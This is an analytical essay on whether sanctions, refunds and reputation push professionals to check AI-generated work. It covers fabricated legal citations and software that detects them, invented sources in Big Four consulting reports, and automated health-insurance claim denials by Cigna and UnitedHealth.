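In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often eight versions of ChatGPT, each once the default for free users, invented legal citations. They gave every version the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations, counting one as invented if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, but rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

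If errors are independent, a 30-citation brief has an 87% chance of containing at least one fake at a fabrication rate of 6.57%, and a 31% chance at 1.23%. For each sanction, the table gives the probability of discovery below which skipping the lookup saves money. It assumes a lookup catches every fake, and includes a hypothetical better model that invents one citation in a thousand.

| Citations that are fake | Briefs with at least one fake | Sanction of $1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $109,700 |
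|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% | 87% | 17% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.16% |
| 1.23% | 31% | 48% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.44% |
| 0.1% | 3% | Skipping always pays | Skipping always pays | 51% | 4.6% |

A lawyer who pasted in a GPT-5.1 draft and expected a $5,000 fine if caught should have looked up the citations unless the chance of being caught was below about 3.4%. Fakes probably cluster in a few bad drafts, so fewer briefs would contain any fake, and every such threshold for checking would be higher.

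The bigger problem with the $5,000 column is that most lawyers who are caught do not pay $5,000. If one in ten does, as the January list roughly suggests, and the rest pay nothing, the average fine is $500. The lookup is then worth doing only if the chance of discovery exceeds 34% with GPT-5.1, or 97% with the better GPT-4o model. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to keep lawyers checking. A bar referral, an angry client or a judge who no longer trusts their briefs could easily cost a lawyer the equivalent of $10,000, and these can follow even when the court only issues a warning.

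Nobody knows how likely an invented citation is to be discovered. The chance should be far higher than for hiring software, but courts miss some fakes. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge warned a man without a lawyer but did not determine whether his brief contained invented material. Charlotin's checking software found at least two hallucinations in it. An opponent who is too busy, or who also has no lawyer, may not check either.

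In the bottom row, skipping the check may be the better choice for society as well as for the lawyer. If one fake does $5,000 of harm to the opponent, the court and the client, checking a brief with a 3% chance of containing one prevents about $148 of harm, slightly less than the $150 cost. This holds only when a person does the lookups, because software can now do them for almost nothing.

Looking up a case shows that it exists, but a lawyer has to read it to find out whether it supports the point. At 15 minutes a case, reading all 30 takes seven and a half hours and costs $2,250. Even if every AI draft contained an error that reading would reveal, a $5,000 sanction would justify the reading only if the lawyer otherwise had more than a 45% chance of being caught.

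### Do sanctions keep lawyers checking?

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, says lawyers now check AI-written briefs because they risk sanctions, malpractice suits and damaged reputations. In Cao's model, which has much the same structure as the firm's rule, people check when their ability to tell good work from bad, multiplied by what is at stake, exceeds the cost of checking. Cao expects checking to disappear from many fields as AI output gets harder to judge, but treats law as an exception because the stakes remain high.

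That may be true of most lawyers, but Cao's evidence is a 2023 sanctions decision and a judge's order requiring lawyers to certify their AI use. These show that penalties and rules exist, but they don't measure how many lawyers check AI output.

Some evidence suggests that penalties don't deter lawyers from filing invented citations. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and quote judges who raised penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." They also cite lawyers who told courts they hadn't had time to check. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who filed an invented citation after promising not to do so again (Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*). But penalties can deter some lawyers without stopping all of them, just as burglary laws can deter some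 burglars without preventing every burglary.

Critics of sanctions can point to the rising annual total, which at first looks worse for Cao. Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390 cases by 23 November, compared with 944 from all earlier years combined. Supporters can point to the decline within 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with only 117 so far in the fourth.

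Part of the recent fall is probably due to decisions being added to the database late. In late January 2026 the database held 912 cases, at least 50 of them from that month, so no more than 862 were from earlier years. By November it held 944 from those earlier years, an increase of at least 82, or about 10%. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grows by the same proportion, it will reach about 410, which is still a decline but a smaller one.

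Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that he does not consider hallucinations a major problem. If he is right, lawyers may be checking AI output no more than before. They may even be checking less, since a lower error rate reduces the value of a check.

Separating these explanations would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs reached the courts. Stanford researchers tried to estimate a similar figure for complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that in Santa Clara County, California, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. For complaints from people without lawyers, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while about a third of complaints from lawyers showed such signs (Focal News'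 *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026)).

If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled while the number of discovered fakes rose by 60%, the rate of discovered fakes per filing would have fallen by a fifth. Lawyers could therefore be getting more careful even as the annual count of fakes climbs. But estimates of how many filings are AI-assisted are unreliable. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%. Even a perfect count of AI-written complaints would be the wrong denominator, because a complaint usually cites fewer cases than a brief does.

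The mix of filers has also changed. People without lawyers filed about 11% of US federal civil suits for two decades, then 16.8% in fiscal 2025, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. *Pro Se Automation* found that the share of sampled federal complaints flagged as AI-written rose from essentially zero before generative AI to more than 18% in 2026. Many of these people do not know that AI invents cases, so a fine imposed on a lawyer in another state can hardly deter them. A test of Cao's claim would have to exclude people who file without lawyers.

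Detection has also changed since *Mata*. Opponents and judges now expect fake citations, and Charlotin receives referrals and runs automated searches. More searching raises the number of cases found even if lawyers' behaviour stays the same.

Researchers could test this better by taking a random sample of lawyers' briefs from each quarter since 2022 and looking up every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. This would measure the rate of fake citations directly, and comparing the results with the database would give a rough estimate of the chance that a fake is discovered. To isolate the effect of sanctions, researchers could then compare courts that punish heavily with courts that mostly warn, over the same months, when lawyers in both had the same tools.

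### Errors that survive a lookup

Fewer invented cases would not necessarily mean fewer wrong citations. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters in the October database, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. A single filing can contain both kinds of error. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

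Paid research tools have this problem too. They look up real documents before answering, which reduces inventions, but in a test that Demir cites they still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI features of Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big American research services, often cite cases that do not support the point they are cited for. AI-written briefs can also fail in subtler ways that the opponent has no reason to complain about. Hicks describes briefs that concede points unnecessarily or drop strong arguments from earlier filings.

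Subtler errors are therefore less likely to be caught and take longer to check. Any opponent can look up an invented case in a minute. Checking a misstated holding takes perhaps 15 minutes of reading, and the lawyer who wrote the brief can usually argue that it was a fair interpretation. A needless concession may be visible only to someone who knows the client's case, and it harms only the client. Courts have mostly sanctioned lawyers for invented cases, which are the easiest errors to prevent.

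### The verification-value paradox

AI may not save lawyers much time if they have to read every case anyway. The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj calls this the "verification-value paradox." AI makes legal work faster, but because it can be wrong and lawyers have strict duties to the court, each gain in speed creates a matching need to check the output by hand. Yuvaraj concludes that the net value to lawyers is often negligible.

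*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply on the Canadian legal site Slaw, denies that there is a paradox. It argues that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a draft of, say, 60% quality is quicker than starting with a blank page. It adds that many litigators have never read all the cases they cite, that general chatbots are the wrong tool for legal research, that people make mistakes too, and that the technology is improving. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes.

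A British lawyer replied in the comments that ordinary research leads to real cases, which lawyers read along the way, whereas someone checking an AI draft may have to search for a case that never existed. The lawyer added that many lawyers use general chatbots, whether or not they should, and that checking the AI's citations does not reveal the relevant cases it left out.

Neither side has measured the quantities in dispute. Suppose a brief takes 20 hours by hand, including seven and a half hours to read its 30 cases. With an AI draft, a lawyer who spends five hours editing and still reads the cases needs 12.5 hours. That saves seven and a half hours, so the strong version of the paradox fails. But a lawyer who skips the reading saves 15 hours. Half of that saving comes from dropping the check, and at $300 an hour that half is worth $2,250 per brief.

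AI saves a careful lawyer less time when it cites more cases. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document and cited less familiar cases. With 50 cases to read instead of 30, the lawyer needs 17.5 hours and saves only 2.5. For a research memo, where reading the cases is most of the work, AI may save no time at all. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for such memos and weakest for contracts, letters and other work in which a lawyer can judge the draft by reading it.

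Many litigators cited cases without reading them before AI, but the habit was safer then. A citation copied from an old brief at least referred to a real case that some lawyer had once found. Taking the same shortcut with an AI draft produces errors much more often.

### Software that checks citations

The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free tool that looks up one citation at a time, and a version for developers that compares a whole brief with more than 18 million citations in its CourtListener database, as Hicks explains. A match shows that the case exists, but a failure to match is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the database is incomplete. The lookup also doesn't check whether a case supports the argument or whether a later court overturned it.

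Liu and colleagues tested whether AI systems could find citation errors in legal writing. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used AI to draft them, and planted errors in half: invented cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided. The systems could search legal databases and the web.

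The researchers scored the systems on recall, the share of planted errors a system found, and precision, the share of its warnings that were correct. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are. Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8 had the best F1, 68.8%, with 62.8% recall and 76.1% precision. GPT-5 found more of the errors, 84.4%, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct.

Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Four of the five models in the researchers' own search setup found more than 80% of invented cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 was the best at finding wrong page numbers but caught only 52.8% of them, partly because official page numbers are often available only through paid services. It found 83.2% of misstated holdings, while weaker models found only about half of the errors in quotations and holdings. Missing records also caused false alarms. Of 132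 correct citations that CourtListener could not match, Gemini 2.5 Flash called 65.9% hallucinated and GPT-5 called 25% hallucinated.

False alarms would make up a larger share of warnings in real briefs, which contain fewer errors. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark were wrong, and Claude Code's scores there imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 6% of the correct ones. If only 2% of citations were wrong, a thousand citations would produce about 13 true warnings and 63 false ones, so a court that punished people based on these warnings would mostly punish innocent people. A lawyer could tolerate the false warnings, because a 30-citation brief would have about two to look into instead of 30 citations to look up.

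Machine checking is getting very cheap. Demir tested whether "decision models," which pick from a list of answers and attach a probability to each, could choose which of five holdings a cited case stood for. The best one was right 88.1% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 88.2% of the time and cost 66 cents per thousand questions, 55 times as much. The models did worse when Demir replaced the right answer with "none of these," picking a wrong holding in 30% to 86% of those questions. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations but left more questions for a person to review.

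If lookups cost almost nothing, even a weak sanction is enough to make a lawyer run them. Courts could also run them on every filing as it arrives. For invented cases, that would push the discovery probability close to one, and a modest penalty would do. With a 31% chance of a fake in each brief, a certain sanction of $484 justifies even the $150 manual lookup. A clerk could simply return a brief with unmatched citations and ask for copies of the cases, which costs an honest lawyer a few minutes and leaves someone who invented them with nothing to send. (After *Mata*, the clerk would have to check the copies too.)

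Lawyers may buy a cheap check that the cited cases exist and never read them. Proposed rules in two states try to prevent this by requiring more than proof that a case exists. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate, and a Texas proposal would have anyone who signs a filing vouch for its quotations and holdings as well as its citations, according to Demir. Enforcing either rule would still require someone to read the cases.

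People without lawyers benefit most from cheap ways to check citations, because they often have no other way. Liu and colleagues note that commercial services can charge up to $100 per query, and warn that raising fines without opening up court records could drive these people away from AI. In Canada, where a free public database covers every court, a tribunal said that checking a case takes "a simple search."

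## Consultants' reports with invented sources

Consultants' reports, like lawyers' briefs, can contain invented sources, but no opponent gains by exposing them. The client asked for the report and may already be acting on it. Since 2025, outsiders have found invented or garbled sources in publications from each of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Only Deloitte in Australia is reported to have repaid any money, and it returned less than a quarter of its fee.

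### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there, with a book he had never heard of. Paoli (2025) writes in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Rudge alerted the press. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations list the works that a journalist then asked about. Two were nonexistent books attributed to Burton Crawford, one cited on five different pages. A third was an article nobody could trace, and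 a fourth was a real article under a false title. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

In a letter explaining the errors, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had used AI tools just before delivery to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. It said they then reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others. So Deloitte did check the output, but its check had a low catch rate, perhaps because formatting footnotes seemed too routine to need careful review.

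The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI, but only to analyse computer code. According to the department, Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte wrote that it had told the department what caused the errors, but the department replied that Deloitte had never mentioned AI as the cause.

In September 2025 the department demanded the final instalment back, and Deloitte repaid it. The instalment was A$97,587.11 including tax, about 22% of the fee, so Deloitte kept roughly A$342,000.

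Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer directed a review of the report, and the department published a corrected version in October with the same recommendations. Within two weeks, Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* that this version had new citation errors. Two academics suspected that Deloitte had replaced invented works with real ones that had little to do with welfare compliance. The department published another corrected version in February 2026, according to its web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*.

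### Deloitte Canada, KPMG and PwC

Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a 526-page plan for health-care staffing in Newfoundland and Labrador, which the province released in May 2025. The province paid just under C$1.6 million for it, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). That November, a local news site, The Independent, found that at least four of the plan's citations were to papers that do not exist. One listed as an author Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor who had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations.

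In March 2026 the province was still "reviewing options related to compensation", according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). Ricochet's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, a follow-up from August, mentions no repayment. It reports that a resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided it had no jurisdiction because the province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, and the regulator oversees only the separate accounting firm.

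KPMG and PwC had no client to repay, because the reports were their own publications. In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report on how companies use AI agents, which it had published in October 2025. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations and found that only five accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 had altered titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. About half of the claims with citations appeared to be false or misattributed. For example, KPMG wrote that a Japanese railway was using AI agents and apparently cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

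GPTZero sells software that detects such errors, so it gains from finding them. But according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), four of the organisations that KPMG had written about also disputed its account of how they use AI. They were Transport for London, the Swiss bank UBS, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service.

A later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covers four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. Only four of their citations met GPTZero's strict definition of a fake, but many more did not support the claims they were cited for. One report promoted a system called "Citizen Pulse" and named four governments as users, including Denmark and the United States, but none of the cited sources mentions the system. GPTZero also found three popular chatbots repeating false claims from another of the reports,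 so people who never read that report could be misled. PwC Middle East said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", according to The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*.

### Why clients rarely find the errors

Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. A patient who recovers, for instance, may not know whether the treatment helped. Consulting is similar. A government often hires consultants because it lacks the expertise to do the work itself, which also makes it a poor judge of the result. If it follows the advice and things go badly, it cannot tell how they would have gone otherwise.

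Citations are an exception, because anyone can look them up. But the client has paid someone else to do the research and has little reason to repeat it. It may not welcome bad news either. The Australian department warned Deloitte that the errors created "reputational risk for both the department and Deloitte". In Newfoundland, officials showed Deloitte a draft of the government's reply to journalists, and Deloitte asked for a small edit, according to emails that Ricochet describes. (The health department says it consulted Deloitte only about the timeline of the review.)

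Both governments defended the reports, perhaps rightly. The Newfoundland department said the plan's lasting value was its model for forecasting staff needs, which the false citations did not affect. But a client that defends a report is in a weak position to demand much of its money back.

An academic, a news site and a software company exposed the invented sources in these four cases by reading published documents. Outsiders like these can't read a confidential report, so its errors are much less likely to be discovered.

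Clients are better able to catch errors when they can compare a report with their own records. In New Zealand, a NZ$435,000 Deloitte report claimed that Wellington's city council had 330 too many staff. Council papers later listed several errors, including counting every employee at a full-time salary, and gave a more accurate figure of 284 or possibly lower, according to RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026). The mayor did not say which parts AI had written, and Deloitte stands by the report. People could easily have made these mistakes without AI. Checking the citations would not have revealed them, but they matter more than a false footnote because the recommendation to cut jobs depended on them.

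### What a refund can deter

Suppose a report like the Australian one has 200 citations, and a junior consultant costs A$150 an hour. Looking up each source takes ten minutes, so looking up all 200 costs A$5,000. Reading each source to see whether it supports the text takes 40 minutes, or A$20,000 for the whole report. Having a second team redo the main analysis costs A$50,000. Suppose also that each check has a one-in-four chance of finding an error that would lead to a refund if outsiders discovered it. The table shows how likely outsiders must be to discover such an error for each check to save the firm money.

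| Check | Cost | With the actual refund (A$97,587) | With a full refund (A$440,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up every source | A$5,000 | 20% | 4.5% |
| Read every source | A$20,000 | 82% | 18% |
| Redo the main analysis | A$50,000 | Never saves money | 45% |

With the refund Deloitte actually paid, even the cheapest check saves money only if outsiders would find at least one error in five. Deeper checks save money only if the chance of discovery is much higher, but they catch the errors outsiders are least likely to notice.

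Raising the refund helps only up to a point, because a refund cannot exceed the fee. If a faulty report does A$100,000 of harm and outsiders expose one in ten, the sanction for each exposed report must be A$1 million for the expected sanction to equal the harm. That is more than twice the fee. A full refund would be enough only if outsiders exposed at least 23% of faulty reports. The actual refund would fall slightly short of the harm even if they exposed every one.

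The refund may still have been fair compensation. If only the footnotes and one case summary were wrong, the department suffered little beyond lost staff time and some embarrassment, and A$97,587 may have covered that. A client that had lost more could in principle sue for more than it had paid, but it would have to prove its loss. Deloitte's letters to the department also carry a notice that a professional standards scheme limits the firm's liability.

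Some of these checks cost more than the harm they prevent, even when harm to the whole of society is counted. If reading every source costs A$20,000 and has a one-in-four chance of finding an error, it is worth doing only when a faulty report would do more than A$80,000 of harm. A report that nobody will act on may need only the lookup.

Software can make looking up sources much less work, and it also helps outsiders find errors in published reports. But consultants often cite sources without links or full titles, which is partly why GPTZero could not trace 12 of KPMG's citations. A firm worried that outsiders will find its errors could cite more vaguely, unless clients insist on links.

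### Does reputation do the work of a fine?

Consultants depend on clients' trust, so losing future work could deter them more than any refund. If outsiders expose 5% of faulty reports, reading every source saves the firm in the example money only if exposure would cost it at least A$1.6 million. The refund accounts for about A$0.1 million of that. If the firm earns a 20% profit on its fees, it would have to lose A$7.5 million of work to lose the other A$1.5 million. That is about 17 contracts the size of the Australian one. A large consulting firm could lose that much work if a few government departments stopped hiring it.

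There is little sign that clients left, though. The Australian department declined to say whether it would hire Deloitte again, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). News reports on the Australian and Canadian cases don't mention any contract that Deloitte lost as a result. Researchers could test this better by using public procurement records to compare Deloitte's share of Australian government consulting before and after October 2025. Any loss may be small, because all of the Big Four have now had similar trouble and a client that wants one of them cannot switch to one with a clean record.

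The firms' own behaviour offers some evidence too. Deloitte's corrected Australian report still contained citation errors, even though the press was watching and the firm's Chief Risk Officer was in charge of the review. The Newfoundland plan is weaker evidence, because it came out before the Australian scandal and so cannot show that Deloitte failed to learn from it. KPMG published its report in the month that Deloitte's refund made headlines, and did not withdraw it until the following June. Firms put out publications like this to build their reputations, yet KPMG and PwC did not check theirs well enough.

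An error harms a firm's reputation, or leads to a refund, only if someone finds it. One could argue that concern for reputation still makes firms check, because these are a handful of failures among a great many reports and firms probably check paid work more carefully than marketing. But nobody has checked a random sample of consultants' reports, so the overall error rate is unknown.

Sharing a name further weakens these firms' incentive to check. Deloitte's national firms are legally separate, and each is liable only for its own acts. If the Canadian firm loses a client because of an Australian scandal, the Australian partners do not bear that loss. Chris Bruce, the resident who complained to the Newfoundland regulator, told Ricochet that Deloitte's consultants benefit from the good name of its accountants without having to follow the accountants' rules.

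### New rules and contract terms

None of the firms has announced a specific new check in its public statements on these cases. Deloitte Canada promised to keep "evolving our governance and practices" on AI, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reports that PwC pointed to quality controls it already had. A new rule might not help much, since Deloitte had already trained its Australian team to review AI output against the sources.

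Newfoundland and Labrador has gone further by requiring companies that bid for provincial work to say whether and how they intend to use AI, which its 2023 contract with Deloitte did not mention. The province can refuse a proposed use and audit what the company does. Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia told The Canadian Press that they had no such provisions.

A disclosure rule alone would probably not have prevented the Australian errors. Deloitte disclosed that it planned to use AI on the computer code, but the errors came from a different use that it had not mentioned. The right to audit could uncover such uses, but only if the province exercises it.

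Australia's Greens have proposed banning suppliers from federal work for up to five years for unethical conduct. A ban could cost a firm far more than the price of one report. But the Finance Department called Deloitte's conduct "troubling" rather than unethical, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The ban might therefore not have applied to Deloitte.

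A client could instead hold back the final instalment until someone has looked up a random sample of the 200 citations. Checking a sample of 20 would cost about A$500. If 20 of the 200 citations were fake, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one. If only four were fake, the chance would be about 35%. With an instalment of A$97,587, a 20% chance is enough to make it worthwhile for the firm to look up every source itself, and both figures are above that.

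## Health insurers' bulk denials of claims

A health insurer that wrongly denies a claim without checking it can save both the cost of the check and the amount of the claim, whereas a consulting firm that misses an invented source saves only the cost of the check. If the insurer owes a patient $350 for a blood test and refuses to pay, it keeps the $350 unless somebody makes it pay.

The insurer's own loss from this error, B in the first section's rule for when a firm checks, is therefore −$350. Even if checking is free, the insurer does better not to look for the error unless the expected penalty is more than $350. Cheap checking software could solve much of the problem with lawyers' citations, but it wouldn't give an insurer a reason to look for claims it should have paid.

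Most of the attention has gone to Cigna's PxDx, which refuses payment for treatment patients have already had, and UnitedHealth's nH Predict, which estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. Patients or their families have sued over both, and neither case has reached trial.

### How PxDx made small denials cheap

Before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, a nurse usually screens it and a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, reviews it. Former executives told ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, that this process can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Cigna used to find it cheaper to pay for a test that cost a few hundred dollars than to deny the claim.

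Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a test with a list of diagnoses that justify it. If the codes don't match, the software marks the claim for denial and a medical director signs the denial. Cigna's internal records show that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials, and former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

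In a 2014 internal presentation, Cigna officials estimated that adding a certain nerve test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Cigna, which was then paying every claim for the test without review, added it to the list. If each denial had needed $200 of ordinary review, the reviews would have cost $3.56 million, more than Cigna would have saved. The cost of review had therefore protected patients with small claims, regardless of how well reviewers spotted errors, and PxDx removed that protection.

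Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing the system, described the insurer's reasoning as "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of the few who appealed. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid the bill. The insurer had to pay nothing beyond the original $350, so losing the appeal was no deterrent.

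### Cigna's answer

Cigna says PxDx is simple code-matching and involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. Its answer to the lawsuit again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). Most programmers would call a code-matching procedure an algorithm, though few would call it AI. The incentive to skip checking is the same either way, because software picks out the claims to refuse and the insurer decides how carefully anyone looks at them.

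Cigna's other answers are stronger. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that 94% of the claims are paid automatically. If that share held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came out of about five million claims. A doctor who used the wrong diagnosis code can resubmit the claim with the right one, and a doctor in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a claim denied through PxDx.

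PxDx also runs after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting the test. A wrongful denial then mostly moves money from the patient or the doctor to whoever funds the health plan. The loss to society is smaller than the claim and consists mainly of the time people spend disputing bills, the worry, and the care they later avoid because they no longer trust their cover. Spending $200 to review a $135 claim could easily be a bigger loss to society than the errors are. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built PxDx, similarly told ProPublica that manual review of every denial would add administrative expense to medicine.

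But when an insurer puts little effort into its first decision, errors need to be easy to correct. Resubmitting a code may be enough when the doctor's office made a typing error. It would not have helped van Terheyden, because his blood test provided the first evidence of the condition that justified the test.

Cigna adds that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and not to its own profits. Many employers pay their workers' claims themselves and hire Cigna to run the plan. Cigna still has a reason to keep their costs down, because they can hire another administrator. When Cigna is the insurer, it saves the money directly.

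### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the government's health coverage for older and disabled Americans. The government pays them the same amount each month however much care their members use, as the Medicare Rights Center explains, so an insurer keeps what it doesn't spend. Insurers usually require prior authorization, or approval in advance, for expensive care such as a stay in a skilled nursing facility. A patient who is wrongly refused can therefore go without the care, and the harm can be far greater than the bill.

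nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). The tool comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that also works for other insurers. Potter is a former insurance executive who is now a critic of the industry.

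The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. The complaint alleges that it stopped because the algorithm determined that he needed no more. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth knew patients won about 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

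In 2023, the news outlet STAT reported, based on internal documents, that naviHealth aimed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict had projected, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to averages, an employee could still approve a longer stay for one patient, but would have to offset it with shorter stays for others.

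UnitedHealth replies that medical directors make the decisions and that nH Predict does not determine coverage. Both accounts could be partly true, since a doctor may formally decide each case while colleagues handling the patient's file are under pressure to keep to the predicted date.

In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare about an earlier staff investigation that had found such pressure possible. They noted that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. The purchase was in 2020, when insurers could suspend prior authorization because of the pandemic, so part of the increase may have been a return to normal, and it does not prove that nH Predict raised denials.

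### How much an insurer pays back

If the complaint's figures are right, 0.2% of patients appeal and 90% of them win. For each dollar of care it wrongly refuses, UnitedHealth would then pay back an average of $0.0018 (0.002 × 0.9) and keep $0.9982. To remove that gain, each successful appeal would have to cost the insurer about 555 times the claim (0.9982/0.0018), on top of paying the claim. For a $10,000 stay, that is more than $5.5 million.

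The 0.2% figure probably does not measure nH Predict. PBS News Hour, citing federal data, gave the same rate for more than 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021. The complaint against Cigna also uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, although Cigna's own estimate for PxDx was 25 times as high.

More recent figures for Medicare Advantage give much smaller penalties. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers all types of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers' June 2024 decisions on admission to skilled nursing facilities. Healthcare Dive reports on a companion study of two other kinds of facility.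 The table applies the same calculation to each. Nobody has published a success rate for PxDx appeals, so the PxDx row assumes patients win them all.

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned | Paid back per dollar | Extra penalty needed per successful appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | $0.002 | 555 times the claim |
| PxDx, Cigna's estimate | 5% | 100% (assumed) | $0.05 | 19 times |
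| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | $0.09 | 9.8 times |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | About 33% | 36% | $0.12 | 7.3 times |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | About 33% | 43% | $0.14 | 6 times |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | $0.17 | 4.8 times |

Even in the last row, the insurer keeps 83 cents of each dollar. But the extra penalty for a $10,000 stay falls to about $48,000, which a court or regulator could conceivably impose.

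The skilled nursing figures are the closest available to the UnitedHealth case, but they cover refusals to admit patients, while the lawsuit is largely about notices that end a stay early. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many of these notices patients received, how many patients appealed, and how many of those who won soon received another notice. A patient who wins an appeal may get very little extra care if a new notice follows within days.

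### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

The 90% figure in the complaint covers only denials that someone appealed, though Potter notes that social media posts have turned it into a "90% error rate". Appealed denials are not a random sample, because patients and hospitals are more likely to appeal when they have strong evidence, a lot of money at stake or staff who know the procedure. If they pick the strongest cases, the success rate of appeals will be higher than the error rate among all denials. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal and have nobody to do it for them.

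The skilled nursing figures show only that between about 17% and 99% of denials were wrong. Of every 100 denials, patients appealed 18 and won about 17. The low end assumes the insurers were right about all 82 denials that nobody appealed, and the high end assumes they were wrong about all 82. The same calculation with the numbers in the UnitedHealth complaint gives a range of 0.18% to 99.98%.
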